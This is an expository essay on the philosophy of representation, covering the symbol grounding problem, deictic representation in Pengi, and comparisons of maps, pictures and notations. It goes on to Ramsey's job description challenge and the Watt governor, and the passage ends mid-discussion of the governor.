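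In *Situated Cognition* (1994), Slezak argues that one homunculus, the inner reader who understands symbols, is hard to replace with simple mechanisms. A word or a picture has meaning for someone who understands it, so anyone who models inner symbols on words and pictures assumes such a reader. Taking the pattern matcher apart explains how a machine processes `(ON A B)`, but not what makes the list about a block. If the list can be about a block only because someone understands it, simple mechanisms can't replace that person. If it can be about a block without anyone understanding it, inner symbols are less like writing than AI researchers supposed. The regress of inner readers is therefore a problem for representations that need someone to understand them, but not for those that need only a mechanism to respond to them.

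### Meaning by convention

The philosopher Steven Horst drew a related distinction between words and inner states in his 1996 book *Symbols, Computation, and Intentionality*. A written symbol gets its meaning from a community's conventions or its users' intentions. English speakers could have used "cat" for dogs. But no community has conventions about the states of brain cells, and nobody uses their own brain cells intending to mean something by them. So inner states don't have meaning in the same sense as written symbols. Even if such conventions existed, they couldn't explain thought, because people need beliefs and intentions before they can establish a convention.

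Defenders of inner symbols can reply that "symbol" is a technical term here, and that inner symbols get their meaning in some other way, for instance from their causes or functions. Horst's argument doesn't rule this out. But anyone who gives this reply can no longer appeal to the familiar fact that written symbols have meaning, and has to explain how inner symbols get theirs. Horst's conclusion is hard to resist because it applies only to the writing model.

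Some defenders of symbol systems did appeal to people's everyday use of symbols. Slezak quotes Allen Newell, who starts from people's use of books, and of the fish as a symbol of Christianity, and concludes that symbolic activity is essential to the mind. Slezak also reports that the AI researcher Nils Nilsson pointed to libraries full of books as evidence that declarative sentences are a good form for a machine's knowledge. But books have readers who know the language, so they can't show that sentences would mean anything to a machine. In *Situated Action*, a reply to Vera and Simon, Clancey (1993) calls it a "category error" to treat structures in the brain as similar in kind to the symbols people create.

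Horst's argument applies differently to different machines. In the blocks program, A has a meaning by convention, but the convention is the programmer's, not the program's. The words that enter and leave a language model also have conventional meanings. The vectors in between have none, because training produced them and nobody stipulated their meanings. A researcher who labels a direction in activation space "Paris" is describing it, and the description may be wrong. Any content these vectors have must come from something other than convention.

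### Encodings and the symbol grounding problem

In *Representational Content in Humans and Machines*, Bickhard means to refute almost every existing theory of representation. His model is Morse code. Three dots stand for the letter S because someone defined them to, and the code is useful because a telegraph wire can carry dots but not letters. An encoding, in his sense, changes the form of a representation that someone already has. He then argues as follows:

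1. An encoding has content only because it stands in for something that already has content.
2. One encoding may stand in for another, but the chain has to end somewhere.
3. An encoding at the lowest level can't borrow content from any other representation.
4. That leaves only the encoding itself as a source, and "X stands for whatever X stands for" gives X no content at all.
5. So representations can't all be encodings.

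A closely related difficulty is the symbol grounding problem, which the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad named in 1990. Harnad imagined someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Every definition leads to more unfamiliar characters, and the learner never arrives at anything already understood. He proposed connecting the most basic symbols to the world through the senses, using internal analogues of sensory input and learned detectors for categories. A system with grounded symbols for horses and stripes could then combine them to form a symbol for zebras.

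Bickhard thinks that a state doesn't get content by corresponding to something in the world. Activity in a frog's brain corresponds to patterns of light, and a scientist who can observe both may treat the activity as a code for the light. The frog has only the activity, and nothing in the activity specifies what it corresponds to. In his view, this holds whether the correspondence is causal, analogue or the result of training. He applies the point to neural networks. Training gives a network states that correspond to classes of input, but the network doesn't learn that there is a correspondence or what the states correspond to. On this view, a language model that learned from photographs as well as text would have more correspondences but no more content.

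The argument's weak point is its first premise, which is true of Morse code but not obviously true of everything else people call a representation. Those who explain content by causes or functions don't think the lowest-level states borrow their content. Vera and Simon think symbols get their meaning from the perceptual and motor processes that connect them to the surroundings. Bickhard would answer that such a connection gives the system no knowledge of what its states stand for. But if a system had to know what a state represented before the state could represent anything, that knowledge would need content too, and the regress would begin again. Slezak rejects the demand for such knowledge because, he says, nobody inside a brain understands the signals between its cells, just as nobody inside a computer understands its symbols. He thinks symbols need suitable functional relations to one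 another and to the world, of a kind that permits intelligent behaviour, but he admits that what would make such a relation the right one is "the big question".

Bickhard thinks representation is possible and offers his own theory of it, interactivism. His argument establishes that a correspondence noticed by an observer is not enough for representation, whatever form the corresponding state takes. Only the researcher who fits a probe to the image classifier can compare the classifier's activations with the pose of the chair, so more has to be true of the activations before they represent the pose for the classifier.

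### Aboutness as a physical relation

The broadest objection comes from David Chapman, who worked with Agre at MIT, in *A billion tiny spooks*, an unfinished page on his website Meaningness. Chapman argues against the theory that beliefs are physical sentences in the brain, written in a mental language. In his phrase, the theory replaces one big spook, the soul, with innumerable small ones. The belief that snow is white is about snow, which is outside the head. If everything about the mind is physical, then being about snow must be a physical relation between the brain and snow. Chapman holds that nobody has found such a relation and that there are good reasons in principle to think nobody can. If he is right, either the mind isn't wholly physical or the theory of inner sentences is wrong.

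The page doesn't set out the reasons in principle, but one is well known. Ordinary physical relations hold between things that exist, while people can have beliefs about a bridge that nobody ever built. The usual reply is that aboutness may be a complicated relation made up of causes, history and use, with no special link from head to object. A heart has the function of pumping blood because of what hearts did for earlier animals, though no physical thread connects it to them. If content can be explained in a similar way, inner representations are no more mysterious than hearts. Past attempts at such an explanation have failed, which is some evidence against it but far from proof. If Chapman were right, replacing inner sentences with maps, activation vectors or any other inner states wouldn't help, since his premises don't depend on sentences' resemblance to writing.

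Chapman proposes instead to explain people in terms of physical interactions that constantly cross between the inside and the outside. Agre (1997) makes this idea more definite in *Representation and indexicality*, a chapter of *Computation and Human Experience*. Picking up a cup is plainly about the cup, he writes, because one can't describe the movements concisely without mentioning it. AI researchers explained this by saying that the action involves a mental representation of the cup. Agre suggests that the most basic forms of representation are instead aspects of patterns of interaction that extend over time. This is easier to accept when the cup is within reach than when someone is thinking about a cup in another house.

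### Pengi and deictic representation

Agre and Chapman had already built a program, Pengi, to show how much an agent could do by responding to what was in front of it. Pengi, which they described in 1987, plays the video game Pengo, in which bees chase the player's penguin through a maze of ice blocks. The penguin can kill a bee by kicking a block into it. The bees keep moving while the player thinks, so the situation may change before a program can finish planning many moves ahead.

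A conventional program might give each bee a name, store facts such as `(CHASING BEE-3 PENGUIN)` along with the position of every bee and block, and have to keep all these facts up to date. Pengi instead has a state for the bee that is chasing it, and others for the block it is pushing and the corridor it is running along. It has no names for individual bees. These states are deictic representations because each picks out a thing by its relation to what the agent is doing. (Agre and Chapman first called this "indexical-functional representation".) If another bee takes over the chase, the same state concerns the new bee, and rules such as running away when chased still apply.

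These states depend on a visual system that can find the right object on the screen. Blockhead, a later program by Chapman, illustrates the technique by stacking lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake". To find out whether a block has anything on top of it, the program puts one visual marker on the block and moves a second marker up past the top of the stack, then down one block. If the two markers are in the same place, the block is clear. Otherwise the program removes the top block and repeats the check. It never stores a list of which block is on which, because it can always check the scene again. *Vision, Instruction, and Action* (Chapman 1990) describes another system, Sonja, which could also take advice from a human while it acted, and worked out what the advice referred to by looking and acting.

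Vera and Simon point to the limits of Pengi's task. Everything that matters is visible on the screen, the program controls only one penguin, and its designers had to supply rules in advance for every kind of situation it might meet. A deictic state like Pengi's doesn't help an agent find something it can't currently perceive, but it saves a great deal of work in dealing with things the agent can perceive. The idea also appears in later research. Researchers who studied networks trained on the board game Othello found the pieces easier to decode as "mine" and "yours" than as black and white.

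Agre was unsure whether deictic states count, philosophically, as representations. One reason for doubt is that Pengi doesn't store such a state as a record to consult later. But the state can be wrong. If a bee flies along behind the penguin without chasing it, and Pengi's state for the chasing bee picks out that bee, Pengi will run from a bee it could have ignored. It is natural to call this a mistake about the bee, which favours calling the state a representation.

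### Vera and Simon's defence of symbols

A movement called "situated action" grew up around these ideas. Vera and Simon replied that its best systems were symbol systems all along. Like Newell and Simon, they take a symbol to be a pattern that designates something, which may be a kind of sensory input, a movement or another symbol. A symbol needn't be a word, and the system needn't be conscious of it.

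By this definition, Pengi's state for the chasing bee is a symbol that denotes whichever bee is doing the chasing. If applying to different bees at different times kept it from being a symbol, English phrases such as "that bee" and pronouns such as "she" would not be symbols either. Vera also helped build a player of the game Super Mario Bros. 3 on Soar, a well-known symbolic architecture, and the player's attribute for the closest enemy works the same way. Vera and Simon say the same of Rodney Brooks's mobile robots, which convert sonar readings into signals that other parts of the robot evaluate and turn into movement.

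They also show that a conventional symbolic program can act without an internal plan. The Tower of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and a pile of disks of different sizes on the first peg. The player has to move the pile to the third peg, one disk at a time, without putting a disk on a smaller one. The textbook strategy breaks the task into subgoals and keeps a list of them in memory. It can produce the moves without observing the puzzle, but it fails if someone moves a disk partway through.

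Vera and Simon describe a strategy for the Tower of Hanoi that uses only the current positions of the disks. The program finds the largest disk that isn't yet on the third peg and tries to move it there. If another disk is in the way, it tries to move the largest such disk to the remaining peg, and so on until it reaches a disk that is free to move. At the start of a three-disk puzzle, the middle disk blocks the largest and the smallest blocks the middle one, so the program moves the smallest to the third peg. It repeats this procedure after each move and solves the puzzle in seven moves, the fewest possible. If someone interferes, it continues from the new position. People new to the puzzle often use similar strategies and tend to move towards the planned strategy with practice, which counts against the view that skill replaces plans with direct action.

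Vera and Simon argue that skilled action can feel direct because people are unaware of the symbol processing behind it. An experienced driver follows a bend without thinking about the steering wheel. They explain this by a rule such as "if the road curves to the left, turn to the left", whose condition is a symbol produced by elaborate visual processing. Slezak makes a similar point about a case that the psychologist James Greeno had used against symbolic theories. A dieter who needed three quarters of half a cup of cottage cheese measured half a cup, spread it into a circle and cut away a quarter. The dieter did no conscious arithmetic with fractions, but could still have been processing symbols unconsciously.

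Vera and Simon's defence defeats the claim that symbol systems can't respond quickly and flexibly to their surroundings, but it relies on a definition of symbols that has little to do with writing. Symbols may still form structures under this definition, but Pengi's state for the chasing bee could be a single signal on a wire, without the sentence-like parts that Fodor and Pylyshyn thought essential. The state need not be static or portable either. Agre's complaint about the writing model therefore remains largely intact, because Vera and Simon no longer require symbols to have most of the features he objected to.

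Vera and Simon's definition of a symbol doesn't answer Bickhard or Chapman. As Slezak points out, they assume that symbols are patterns that denote things, but the dispute is about how a pattern can denote anything. They refer readers to the philosophers Hilary Putnam and Saul Kripke for a theory of denotation. The definition is also broad. One of their examples is Navlab, a self-driving vehicle that in one version steered with a neural network trained on camera images and a human driver's actions. In a footnote they say they believe the network is symbolic too, but they don't argue for it. If they are right, calling a trained network's activations symbols doesn't settle whether those activations have any of the structure of a sentence, or what they denote.

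## Kinds of representation across media and practices

People represent things in many media besides writing. These media differ in how a representation connects to its subject, what a user has to do, what counts as an error and what anyone can work out from the representation. An inner state that is nothing like a sentence might therefore still resemble a map, a gauge or something else that people already call a representation.

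### Seven familiar representations

| Representation | What ties it to its object | What its user must do | What counts as an error | What it makes easy to work out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sentence "The bridge is closed" | The conventions of English, plus the situation | Know English and work out which bridge it is | The bridge is open | What follows by logic when combined with other sentences |
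| A road map | A survey, a scale and conventions for the marks | Find their own position and apply the scale | A town or road in the wrong place | Distances, directions and routes |
| A photograph | Light from the scene | Recognise what is in it | Distortion by the lens, or a false caption | Shapes, and what stands in front of what |
| A fuel gauge | A float in the tank, and the function engineers gave the needle | Read the needle against the scale | The needle is at half and the tank is nearly empty | Whether the fuel will last |
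| A musical score | Rules of notation | Play or sing the notes | Usually a wrong note by the performer | The same tune in another key |
| The spoken instruction "Turn left at the church" | Convention, plus the time and place of speaking | Find the church and turn | Bad directions, or a wrong turn | Very little without the surroundings |
| A count of laps kept in the head | The runner's habit of adding one per lap | Remember the number and what it counts | A lap missed or counted twice | How many laps remain |

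When a representation doesn't match what it represents, the mistake may lie in either one, depending on what the representation is for. If a map shows a bridge where there isn't one, the map is wrong, but if a violinist plays F where the score has F sharp, the violinist is normally at fault. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe illustrated the difference with a shopping list. A detective who follows the shopper and writes down each purchase may end up with the same words on paper. If both lists include butter but the basket contains margarine, the shopper has made a mistake in shopping, whereas the detective has made a mistake in writing.

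The makers of a fuel gauge set the standard for whether its reading is correct, but it is harder to say when a photograph is wrong. A photograph of a waxwork of Churchill accurately records the waxwork, and an error arises only when someone captions it "Churchill".

The lap count differs from the gauge because each number depends on the one before it. A needle that sticks reads correctly again as soon as it comes free, but a runner who misses a lap will be off by one for the rest of the run, even if they count every later lap correctly. The runner also has to remember what the number counts, which Agre had trouble doing on the track.

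### One arrangement in three formats

Suppose a lighthouse, a chimney and a church stand near a harbour. Two sentences could describe where they are: "The chimney is 3 km east of the lighthouse. The church is 4 km north of the chimney." A map could show the same arrangement with three labelled dots. A vector could give each landmark's distance east and north of the lighthouse, in the order lighthouse, chimney, church:

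$$v = (0, 0, 3, 0, 3, 4).$$

Someone with the map can measure the distance from the lighthouse to the church with a ruler. The sentences don't give the distance, so a reader has to notice the right angle and calculate $\sqrt{3^2 + 4^2} = 5$ km. The vector requires a similar calculation, but the steps are the same for every pair of landmarks, so a simple machine can carry them out.

A linear probe could not compute distances between landmarks for arrangements in general, because that requires squaring and a weighted sum never squares anything. If a researcher's linear probe failed to recover distances from vectors like $v$, that would not show that the vectors lacked the information. A linear probe could find how far north of the lighthouse the church is. The weights (0, −1, 0, 0, 0, 1) give the answer, 4 km. This probe would still work, with adjusted weights, if someone multiplied every such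 vector by the same invertible matrix, even though no single number might then belong to any one landmark.

Sentences can leave a location open more easily than maps or vectors can. "The church is 4 km north or 4 km south of the chimney" is easy to write, but a mapmaker would need a special convention to show it, such as two dots with question marks. In a vector of coordinates, with the chimney at (3, 0), the church could be at (3, 4) or (3, −4). The obvious compromise is to average the two positions, but that gives (3, 0), the location of the chimney itself.

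Sloman (1971), in *Interactions Between Philosophy and Artificial Intelligence*, describes two ways in which maps save work. A single dot gives access to all of a town's spatial relations to other places, and if the town moves, the mapmaker moves one dot. Suppose someone instead writes 45 sentences, one for each pair among ten landmarks. When one landmark moves, nine of the sentences may become false. This comparison slightly exaggerates the advantage of maps, because ten sentences giving each landmark's latitude and longitude would contain the same information, and only one would need changing. The work needed for an inference or an update depends both on the use of sentences and on how they are organised.

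### Resemblance, cause and convention

The best-known classification comes from the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who sorted signs by what connects them to their objects. An icon shares some quality or structure with its object, as a portrait does. An index has a real connection to its object, as a weathervane has to the wind. A symbol depends on a rule or habit, as most words do.

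Photographs are hard to classify because they look like their objects and are also effects of them. Peirce counted them as indices, since the resemblance results from a physical process that forces the picture to match the scene point by point. A road map combines all three kinds of connection, because its layout resembles the ground, a survey connects it with the place, and its symbol for a church is a convention. Peirce's terms therefore work better for classifying connections than for classifying whole representations. By his definition, the image classifier's activations are indices of the photograph, because the pixel values cause them. But the chip's power draw may also be an index of the photograph, so being an index can't be enough to make a state a representation in any demanding sense.

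In his 1968 book *Languages of Art*, the philosopher Nelson Goodman argued that resemblance is not enough for representation. An object resembles itself as closely as possible but rarely represents itself. Resemblance also goes both ways, but a sitter doesn't represent their portrait. A painting of a castle is more like another painting than like a castle, yet it represents the castle. Goodman instead classified systems of symbols by their structure.

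A system is dense, in Goodman's sense, if between any two of its characters there is always a third. An unmarked pressure gauge is dense if every difference in the needle's angle makes a different character. In a notation, the opposite extreme, each mark must belong to at most one character, and each character must apply to a definite class of things that doesn't overlap with any other character's class. It must also be possible in principle to tell which character a mark belongs to and which class a thing belongs to.

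The notes in a standard musical score nearly meet these requirements, though tempo words such as "allegro" don't. Goodman concluded that even a brilliant performance with one wrong note is not a performance of the work. If one wrong note were allowed, he argued, a series of one-note changes could lead from Beethoven's Fifth Symphony to "Three Blind Mice". Most musicians would reject this conclusion, which suggests that the rules of a notation don't fully determine how people use it.

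Goodman recognised that the same instrument can belong to different systems. The minute hand of a watch is part of a notation if people use it only to pick out one of sixty minutes, but not if every tiny movement counts. Digital photographs are harder to classify in his theory. Each pixel typically has one of 256 brightness values per colour, so the number of possible pictures is finite and the system isn't dense, even though people look at these pictures just as they look at prints from film. Activations raise the same difficulty. A computer that stores each one in 16 bits can distinguish at most 65,536 values, but a small difference in an activation usually makes only a small difference to the next layer, which in practice matters more than whether the values are strictly dense.

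### Fregean and analogical representations

Sloman himself classifies representations by how their parts contribute to what the whole represents. In a Fregean representation, named after the logician Gottlob Frege, the parts combine as functions applied to arguments. "The brother of the wife of Tom" applies "the wife of" to Tom and then "the brother of" to the result. The structure of the phrase reflects the steps for finding the man, who needn't have a similar structure. In an analogical representation, such as a map, parts represent parts, and the properties and relations of those parts represent properties and relations in the thing represented.

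Sloman used the distinction to argue that people can reason validly with pictures. For example, circles can stand for classes of people in a room. If circle A is inside circle B, and circle C is entirely outside B, the drawing shows that everyone in A is in B and nobody is in both B and C. It follows that nobody is in both A and C, which one can see from the positions of those two circles. He calls such an inference valid because the structure of the drawings and the rules for interpreting them make it impossible for the premises to fit the room while the conclusion doesn't. This extends the logician's notion of valid inference from sentences to drawings.

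Fregean languages can describe almost any subject, but people need special methods to search efficiently through the possibilities they allow. These languages also allow many expressions that stand for nothing, such as "the largest prime number", whereas pictures of impossible objects are comparatively rare. In an analogical representation, small changes tend to correspond to small changes in the thing represented, so someone looking for a way round a fence can imagine bending a line until it clears it.

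In *Afterthoughts on Analogical Representations*, Sloman corrected some common misunderstandings and withdrew some of his own claims. Analogical representations needn't be continuous, since a list of names in order of height is one. He also denied that every representation is either Fregean or analogical. "She shot him and kissed him" is partly analogical because the order of the verbs suggests the order of events. But he still thought the distinction was real. Replacing "my uncle" with "my elephant" in a sentence doesn't require changing the other words, but replacing a man with an elephant in a picture often requires changing other parts of the picture, because the elephant hides different things.

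Sloman's hardest case is a program that stores facts as separate statements, such as that Ann is taller than Bob and that Bob is taller than Cy. Each statement is Fregean. If the programmer links each statement to others about the same people, the program can find out whether Bob comes between Ann and Cy by following the links in one direction. The network of links then works much like an ordered list. Sloman concluded that a suitably organised Fregean system can provide all the benefits of an analogical one. He also insisted that the program must contain procedures that use a structure's analogical features, and that it isn't enough for an observer to be able to describe the structure as analogical.

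This condition also helps to classify the harbour vector. If a process subtracts one landmark's numbers from another's to find a direction, it uses the sizes of the numbers as positions. If a program instead looks up the whole vector in a table to retrieve the name "Harbour 12", the same numbers work as an arbitrary label. So a map-like pattern in an activation vector isn't enough to make the vector analogical.

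Analogical representations can also hinder reasoning. Sloman gives the example of a person who starts in room A and moves back and forth between rooms A and B 377 times. Simulating the moves would show which room the person ends up in, but it is quicker to notice that an odd number of moves always ends in B.

### Haugeland's argument that contents differ

For Peirce, Goodman and Sloman, a picture and a sentence can differ in kind while being about the same thing. The philosopher John Haugeland went further, according to Roth's *Haugeland on Representational Genera*. He thought that a description and a picture of a dog have contents with different structures, and he rejected the usual view that they can have the same content and differ only in how they relate to it. In his essay "Representational Genera", published around 1990, he distinguished a logical genus, which includes natural languages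 and programming languages, from an iconic genus, which includes pictures, maps and scale models. He also asked whether distributed representations, in which many units together represent many things, form a third genus.

His example compares the sentence "The Earth is round" with a silhouette of the Earth against a bright background. The sentence identifies an object and a property, but the silhouette identifies neither because its content is a pattern of light and dark from some viewpoint. If the Earth were transparent, the sentence could still be true, but the silhouette would be inaccurate.

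Haugeland supported this with an argument about translation. A photograph of a written description shows only how the page looks, so it doesn't translate the description into a picture with the same content. Someone still has to read the words to learn what they describe. Describing a crime scene from a picture requires knowing which objects usually produce such patterns of light. Programs that caption photographs aren't clear counterexamples, because they have learned from many photographs that people had already described.

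Part of this dispute may be about the word "content". Haugeland used it to mean the object as the vehicle represents it. A reader of Roth's post points out that if "content" means the things referred to, the sentence and the silhouette may both represent the Earth and its shape. Another reader suggests a continuum instead of separate genera, with a full-scale model that includes every detail at one end and a sentence at the other. In between, a photograph leaves out the third dimension, a drawing may reduce a nose to a dot, and the London Underground map keeps little more than the order of the stations and their connections. The Underground map doesn't fit neatly into Haugeland's genera because its dots stand for particular stations, as names do, but their arrangement also represents the order of the stations.

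Distributed representation is harder to defend as a genus on his terms. Smolensky's grid of numbers for "John loves Mary" is distributed, but its intended content has the same structure as the sentence. Another distributed set of numbers could represent the layout of the harbour. If genera differ by their contents, these two belong in different genera. Distribution then looks like a matter of vehicle or format, unless distributed states also have their own kind of content.

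Haugeland's argument also gives researchers a reason to be careful with labels. If a probe recovers a chair's pose from a vector, the researcher may write that the vector represents the fact that the chair faces left. That description includes an object and a property, but the vector's content, if it has any, might be closer to the silhouette's, with nothing that picks out a chair.

### Whether one notion fits all maps

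Maps are the favourite example of representation for many philosophers, especially those who explain representation by its use. Butler, in *Using and understanding maps*, argues that no single notion of representation can fit every map or every mapping activity. Butler adds that if a use-based theory can't handle some maps, we should doubt that it can fully account for beliefs or language.

Winther reports in *Models and Maps* that the geographer John Andrews collected 321 definitions of "map" published between 1649 and 1996. The dominant one, a representation in a plane of all or part of the earth's surface, excludes globes and star maps. Some ordinary uses of maps also favour Butler. If a survey map shows a road in the wrong place, the surveyor has made a mistake, but if builders put a road somewhere other than where a planner's map shows it, the mistake is theirs. A map attached to a treaty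 may help to create the border it shows, so there may have been no earlier border for it to get wrong.

In *Maps, models, and representation*, Nguyen and Frigg (2022) argue that one account covers both maps and scientific models. Their DEKI account has four parts: denotation, exemplification, keying-up and imputation. A map denotes a region. It also exemplifies certain properties, such as a 2 cm gap between two dots, which means that it has them and draws attention to them. A key converts these into other properties, so that at a scale of 1:50,000 the gap becomes 1 km. The user then imputes the converted property to the region.

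DEKI describes the survey map well and explains why a map can be useful without looking like the ground. The planner's map fits less easily, because the planner is telling builders where to put a road, not imputing a position to an existing one. One could broaden "imputation" to include instructions, but then the account alone would no longer determine whether a mismatch meant that the map was wrong or that the builders had made a mistake. Whether this variety shows that representation is more than one phenomenon is a separate question.

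### A ship's position from bearings to chart

Studies of maps in use also show how information moves from one medium to another. Hutchins (1995), in *Cognition in the Wild*, studied the navigation team on a US Navy ship and treated the team and its instruments as one computing system. Keller and Bazerman (1996), in *Review Symposium*, describe how up to ten people found the ship's position in San Diego harbour, usually every three minutes:

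1. Two sailors on either side of the ship sight three landmarks through a device called an alidade. For each, they read off a bearing, which is the landmark's direction in degrees from north.
2. They speak the numbers over the intercom to a recorder on the bridge.
3. The recorder writes the numbers in a log and repeats them aloud.
4. A plotter uses a protractor-like tool, the hoey, to mark each bearing as a line on the chart.
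5. The three lines cross to form a triangle, and the plotter takes the ship to be inside it.

A bearing of 045, for instance, means that the landmark is north-east of the ship. The plotter draws a line south-west from the landmark, and the ship is somewhere along that line. Hutchins calls this kind of computation "the propagation of representational state across a variety of media". The sailor at the alidade only needs to find a landmark and read a scale, and doesn't need to know where the ship is. Together with the chart, the numbers in the log already contain the information about the ship's position, but the plotter's lines let the navigator see it at a glance.

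The chart also depends on work done outside the ship. In the same symposium, the sociologist Bruno Latour criticises Hutchins for suggesting that navigators match the chart directly with the world. The sailors match compass readings with landmarks. Nautical engineers had put some of these on the shore because of the map, so people keep the chart and the harbour in agreement partly by changing the harbour.

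*Enaction, Imagination, and Insight* (Hutchins, 2010) returns to the navigator's calculation of speed. The navigator sets the points of a pair of dividers on two positions plotted three minutes apart, moves the dividers to a scale in yards and reads, say, 1,500. A nautical mile is about 2,000 yards, so a ship that covers 1,500 yards in three minutes travels about 15 nautical miles in an hour. The navigator can therefore drop the last two zeros and read the speed, 15 knots, straight from the scale.

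The navigator reads the gap between the dividers' points first as a distance and then as a speed, although the dividers haven't changed. Hutchins concludes that people make material patterns into representations by the way they use them. Inspecting the dividers alone would not reveal which quantity the gap represented. The navigator's practice determines what the gap represents, but the reading is correct only if it matches the ship's movement. If the two positions were four minutes apart instead of three, the same gap would still give a reading of 15 knots, but the ship would be travelling at only 11.25.

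### Hacker's objection to inner representations

The clearest examples so far are all artefacts or things people say. Bennett and Hacker would expect this, because they argue in *The Representational Fallacy in Neuroscience and Psychology* (2024) that the idea of representing something applies most naturally to artefacts. An artefact's medium, such as oil paint, pencil or marble, is clearly distinct from what the artefact depicts. But the ideas, perceptions and images that psychologists call mental representations are supposed to be "all message and no medium". Bennett and Hacker consider this extension of the word confused, and trace it to several sources they also consider confused, including a picture of the mind as an inner realm and the assumption that there must be an answer to how people know that they perceive.

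Hutchins holds that classical cognitive science took its vocabulary from everyday observations of external processes such as writing and calculating, then applied it metaphorically to inner processes that nobody could observe. His earlier book used the same computational language for what happens inside and outside people's heads. By 2010, he thought the classical vocabulary described navigation tools such as charts and dividers well but seemed increasingly irrelevant to what happens inside a brain.

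The lap count shows the force of Bennett and Hacker's objection. A runner who clicks a hand-held counter can look at the medium, which is the counter's wheels. A runner who counts silently has no mark to inspect, and it is unclear what the medium of the thought "23" would be. A neuroscientist could answer that it is some pattern of brain activity, but would then have to show that the pattern is about laps. The runner's ability to count laps doesn't establish that.

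The complaint about a missing medium doesn't apply to a neural network, because its activations are numbers in a computer's memory that an engineer can copy or change. Nor is it enough to object that people first applied the word "representation" to artefacts, since scientists often extend old words successfully. Physicists use "current" for electricity as well as rivers without confusion because they have said what an electric current is and how to measure it. Researchers who extend "representation" to activations need to define and measure it too. The medium is easy to identify, but the content is harder to account for because, as Horst argued about brain cells, it can't come from convention.

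## When an internal state does the work of a representation

An engineer can easily find a network's activations, but still has to explain what they do that makes them representations. In *Representation Reconsidered* (2007), Ramsey made this demand of theories of the mind and named it the "job description challenge". A theory that calls an inner state a representation has to show that the state functions as one and not merely as a cause. Scientists often call a state a representation because it responds to something outside and affects behaviour, but Ramsey objects that many states do both without representing anything.

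### The job description challenge

*Demands on a representational theory* illustrates the challenge with a biologist who claims to have found a pump in an organ. When colleagues ask how the pump works, the biologist says only that it absorbs a chemical. Pumps move material from one place to another, so this one sounds more like a sponge. The biologist may be right that it absorbs the chemical but is wrong to call it a pump.

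The challenge differs from the question of where a representation's content comes from. Someone could know that a compass needle's direction depends on magnetic north without knowing that hikers use the needle to find their way. Ramsey thinks scientists can leave the source of content to philosophers for a while, but must explain what the state does before anyone has a reason to call their theory representational.

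An explanation of this kind can fail by relying on an inner reader who already understands representations. It can also set the standard so low that almost anything meets it. Newell's definition of designation, for instance, requires little more than behaviour that depends on the thing designated. Ramsey points out that how he digests a cold beer depends on what he has already eaten, so by Newell's definition the beer designates his earlier meal.

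Ramsey proposes to look at how a state works and then ask whether people would recognise its role as representing, which he admits takes a judgment call. Rupert, in *Representation and Mental Representation*, gives such intuitions much less weight. He argues that scientists may stipulate a relation between inner states and the world, then find out whether it helps to explain intelligent behaviour. Ramsey defends his approach by pointing out that people expect certain things of anything called a "representation", such as that it can explain a mistake by being false. A technical notion that leaves no room for misrepresentation doesn't justify that expectation. He is right, but it doesn't follow that ordinary intuitions should decide every borderline case.

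### Inner answers and inner maps

In his book, Ramsey tests four kinds of candidate representation, according to Tonneau's (2011) review, *Metaphor and Truth*. Ramsey accepts two, both of which he finds in classical symbol-processing theories.

An input-output representation is an internal state that stands for something, such as a number, and serves as the input or output of a step in a larger computation. Someone who multiplies 23 by 57 starts with numerals that stand for those numbers and ends with a numeral that stands for 1,311. A theory of how the person does it might include smaller steps, such as 23 × 50 = 1,150 and 23 × 7 = 161, followed by an addition. Ramsey argues that if some part of the person really adds, its inputs and outputs must stand for numbers too.

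Tonneau reports that Ramsey later doubts whether these states play a representational role or only seem to. One reason for doubt is that components such as the lists in the blocks program can fit more than one interpretation. For example, an electronic gate that outputs a high voltage only when both inputs are high computes "and" if high voltage means true, but "or" if low voltage means true.

Ramsey is more confident about structural representations. These guide behaviour because relations among their parts match relations among the things represented. Lee and Calder (2023), in *The many problems with S-representation (and how to solve them)*, give the example of a rat's "cognitive map". Certain cells in the rat's brain fire at particular places, and the firing rates and the strengths of the connections between cells correspond to distances. They list four conditions that are together enough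 for structural representation:

- The state's structure corresponds to the structure of something that matters to the task.
- The system uses this correspondence to guide its behaviour.
- The system can use the state "offline", as a rat does when it plans a route before setting off.
- The system can detect a mismatch between the state and the world, and then update the state.

A state that meets these conditions passes Ramsey's test because it stands in for something else while the system works out a problem, much as a map stands in for the terrain while a mountaineer plans a route.

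### Receptors

Ramsey uses "receptor" to mean a state that responds reliably to some condition. For instance, cells in the frog's retina respond to small moving shapes, and many neuroscientists would say they represent bugs. Ramsey replies that a gun's firing pin responds just as reliably to the trigger and passes the effect on, yet nobody thinks it represents the trigger.

The philosopher Fred Dretske had tried to rule out such cases by requiring that a state have its place in the system because of what it indicates. Suppose a farmhand has an inner state that responds to cows and occasionally, by mistake, to horses, and that leads the farmhand to fetch a milking stool. The state's physical properties trigger the movement, but they don't explain why the farmhand fetches a stool rather than a saddle. The explanation is that fetching a stool was useful in the past when a cow was there. In Rupert's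 summary, Dretske calls a fact like this a structuring cause because it explains why the causal chain is structured as it is.

Ramsey accepts that Dretske asks the right question, but he isn't satisfied with the answer. He imagines planting a tree in his backyard for its shade. The shadow depends on the position of the sun, and he planted the tree because of that dependence. The shadow still doesn't represent the sun's position, because he uses it only to keep cool.

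Rupert defends receptors by adding three conditions. The state must belong to a system whose parts together explain intelligent behaviour, it must help produce behaviour towards the things it responds to, and it must owe its role to distinctively cognitive processing. One of his examples of such processing is backpropagation, the standard method of training a neural network, which traces an error back through the layers to adjust the weights. The firing pin and the tree fail these conditions, but a unit in a trained network might well meet the last two.

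Ramsey could object that belonging to an intelligent system doesn't change what a state does. But a thing's function often depends on what surrounds it, as a heart's function depends on the blood vessels. The condition about behaviour is also the most useful for a network, because researchers can test it by changing the state and seeing how the output changes.

### The Watt governor

The most disputed example is James Watt's governor, which kept a steam engine running at a steady speed despite changes in load and steam pressure. A vertical spindle turns with the engine's flywheel and carries two hinged arms with metal balls on their ends. If the flywheel speeds up, the balls swing outwards and the arms rise. A linkage then partly closes the throttle valve, so less steam reaches the engine and the flywheel slows down. If the flywheel turns too slowly, the arms fall and the valve opens.

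At a constant speed, the arms settle at the angle $\theta$ from the vertical where the effects of rotation and gravity balance:

$$\cos\theta = \frac{g}{l\,\omega^2}.$$

Here $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity, $l$ the length of the arms and $\omega$ the rate at which the spindle turns, in radians per second. For arms half a metre long, the angle is about 44° at 50 turns a minute and about 60° at 60 turns a minute. An onlooker could therefore read the engine's steady speed from the arms' angle.

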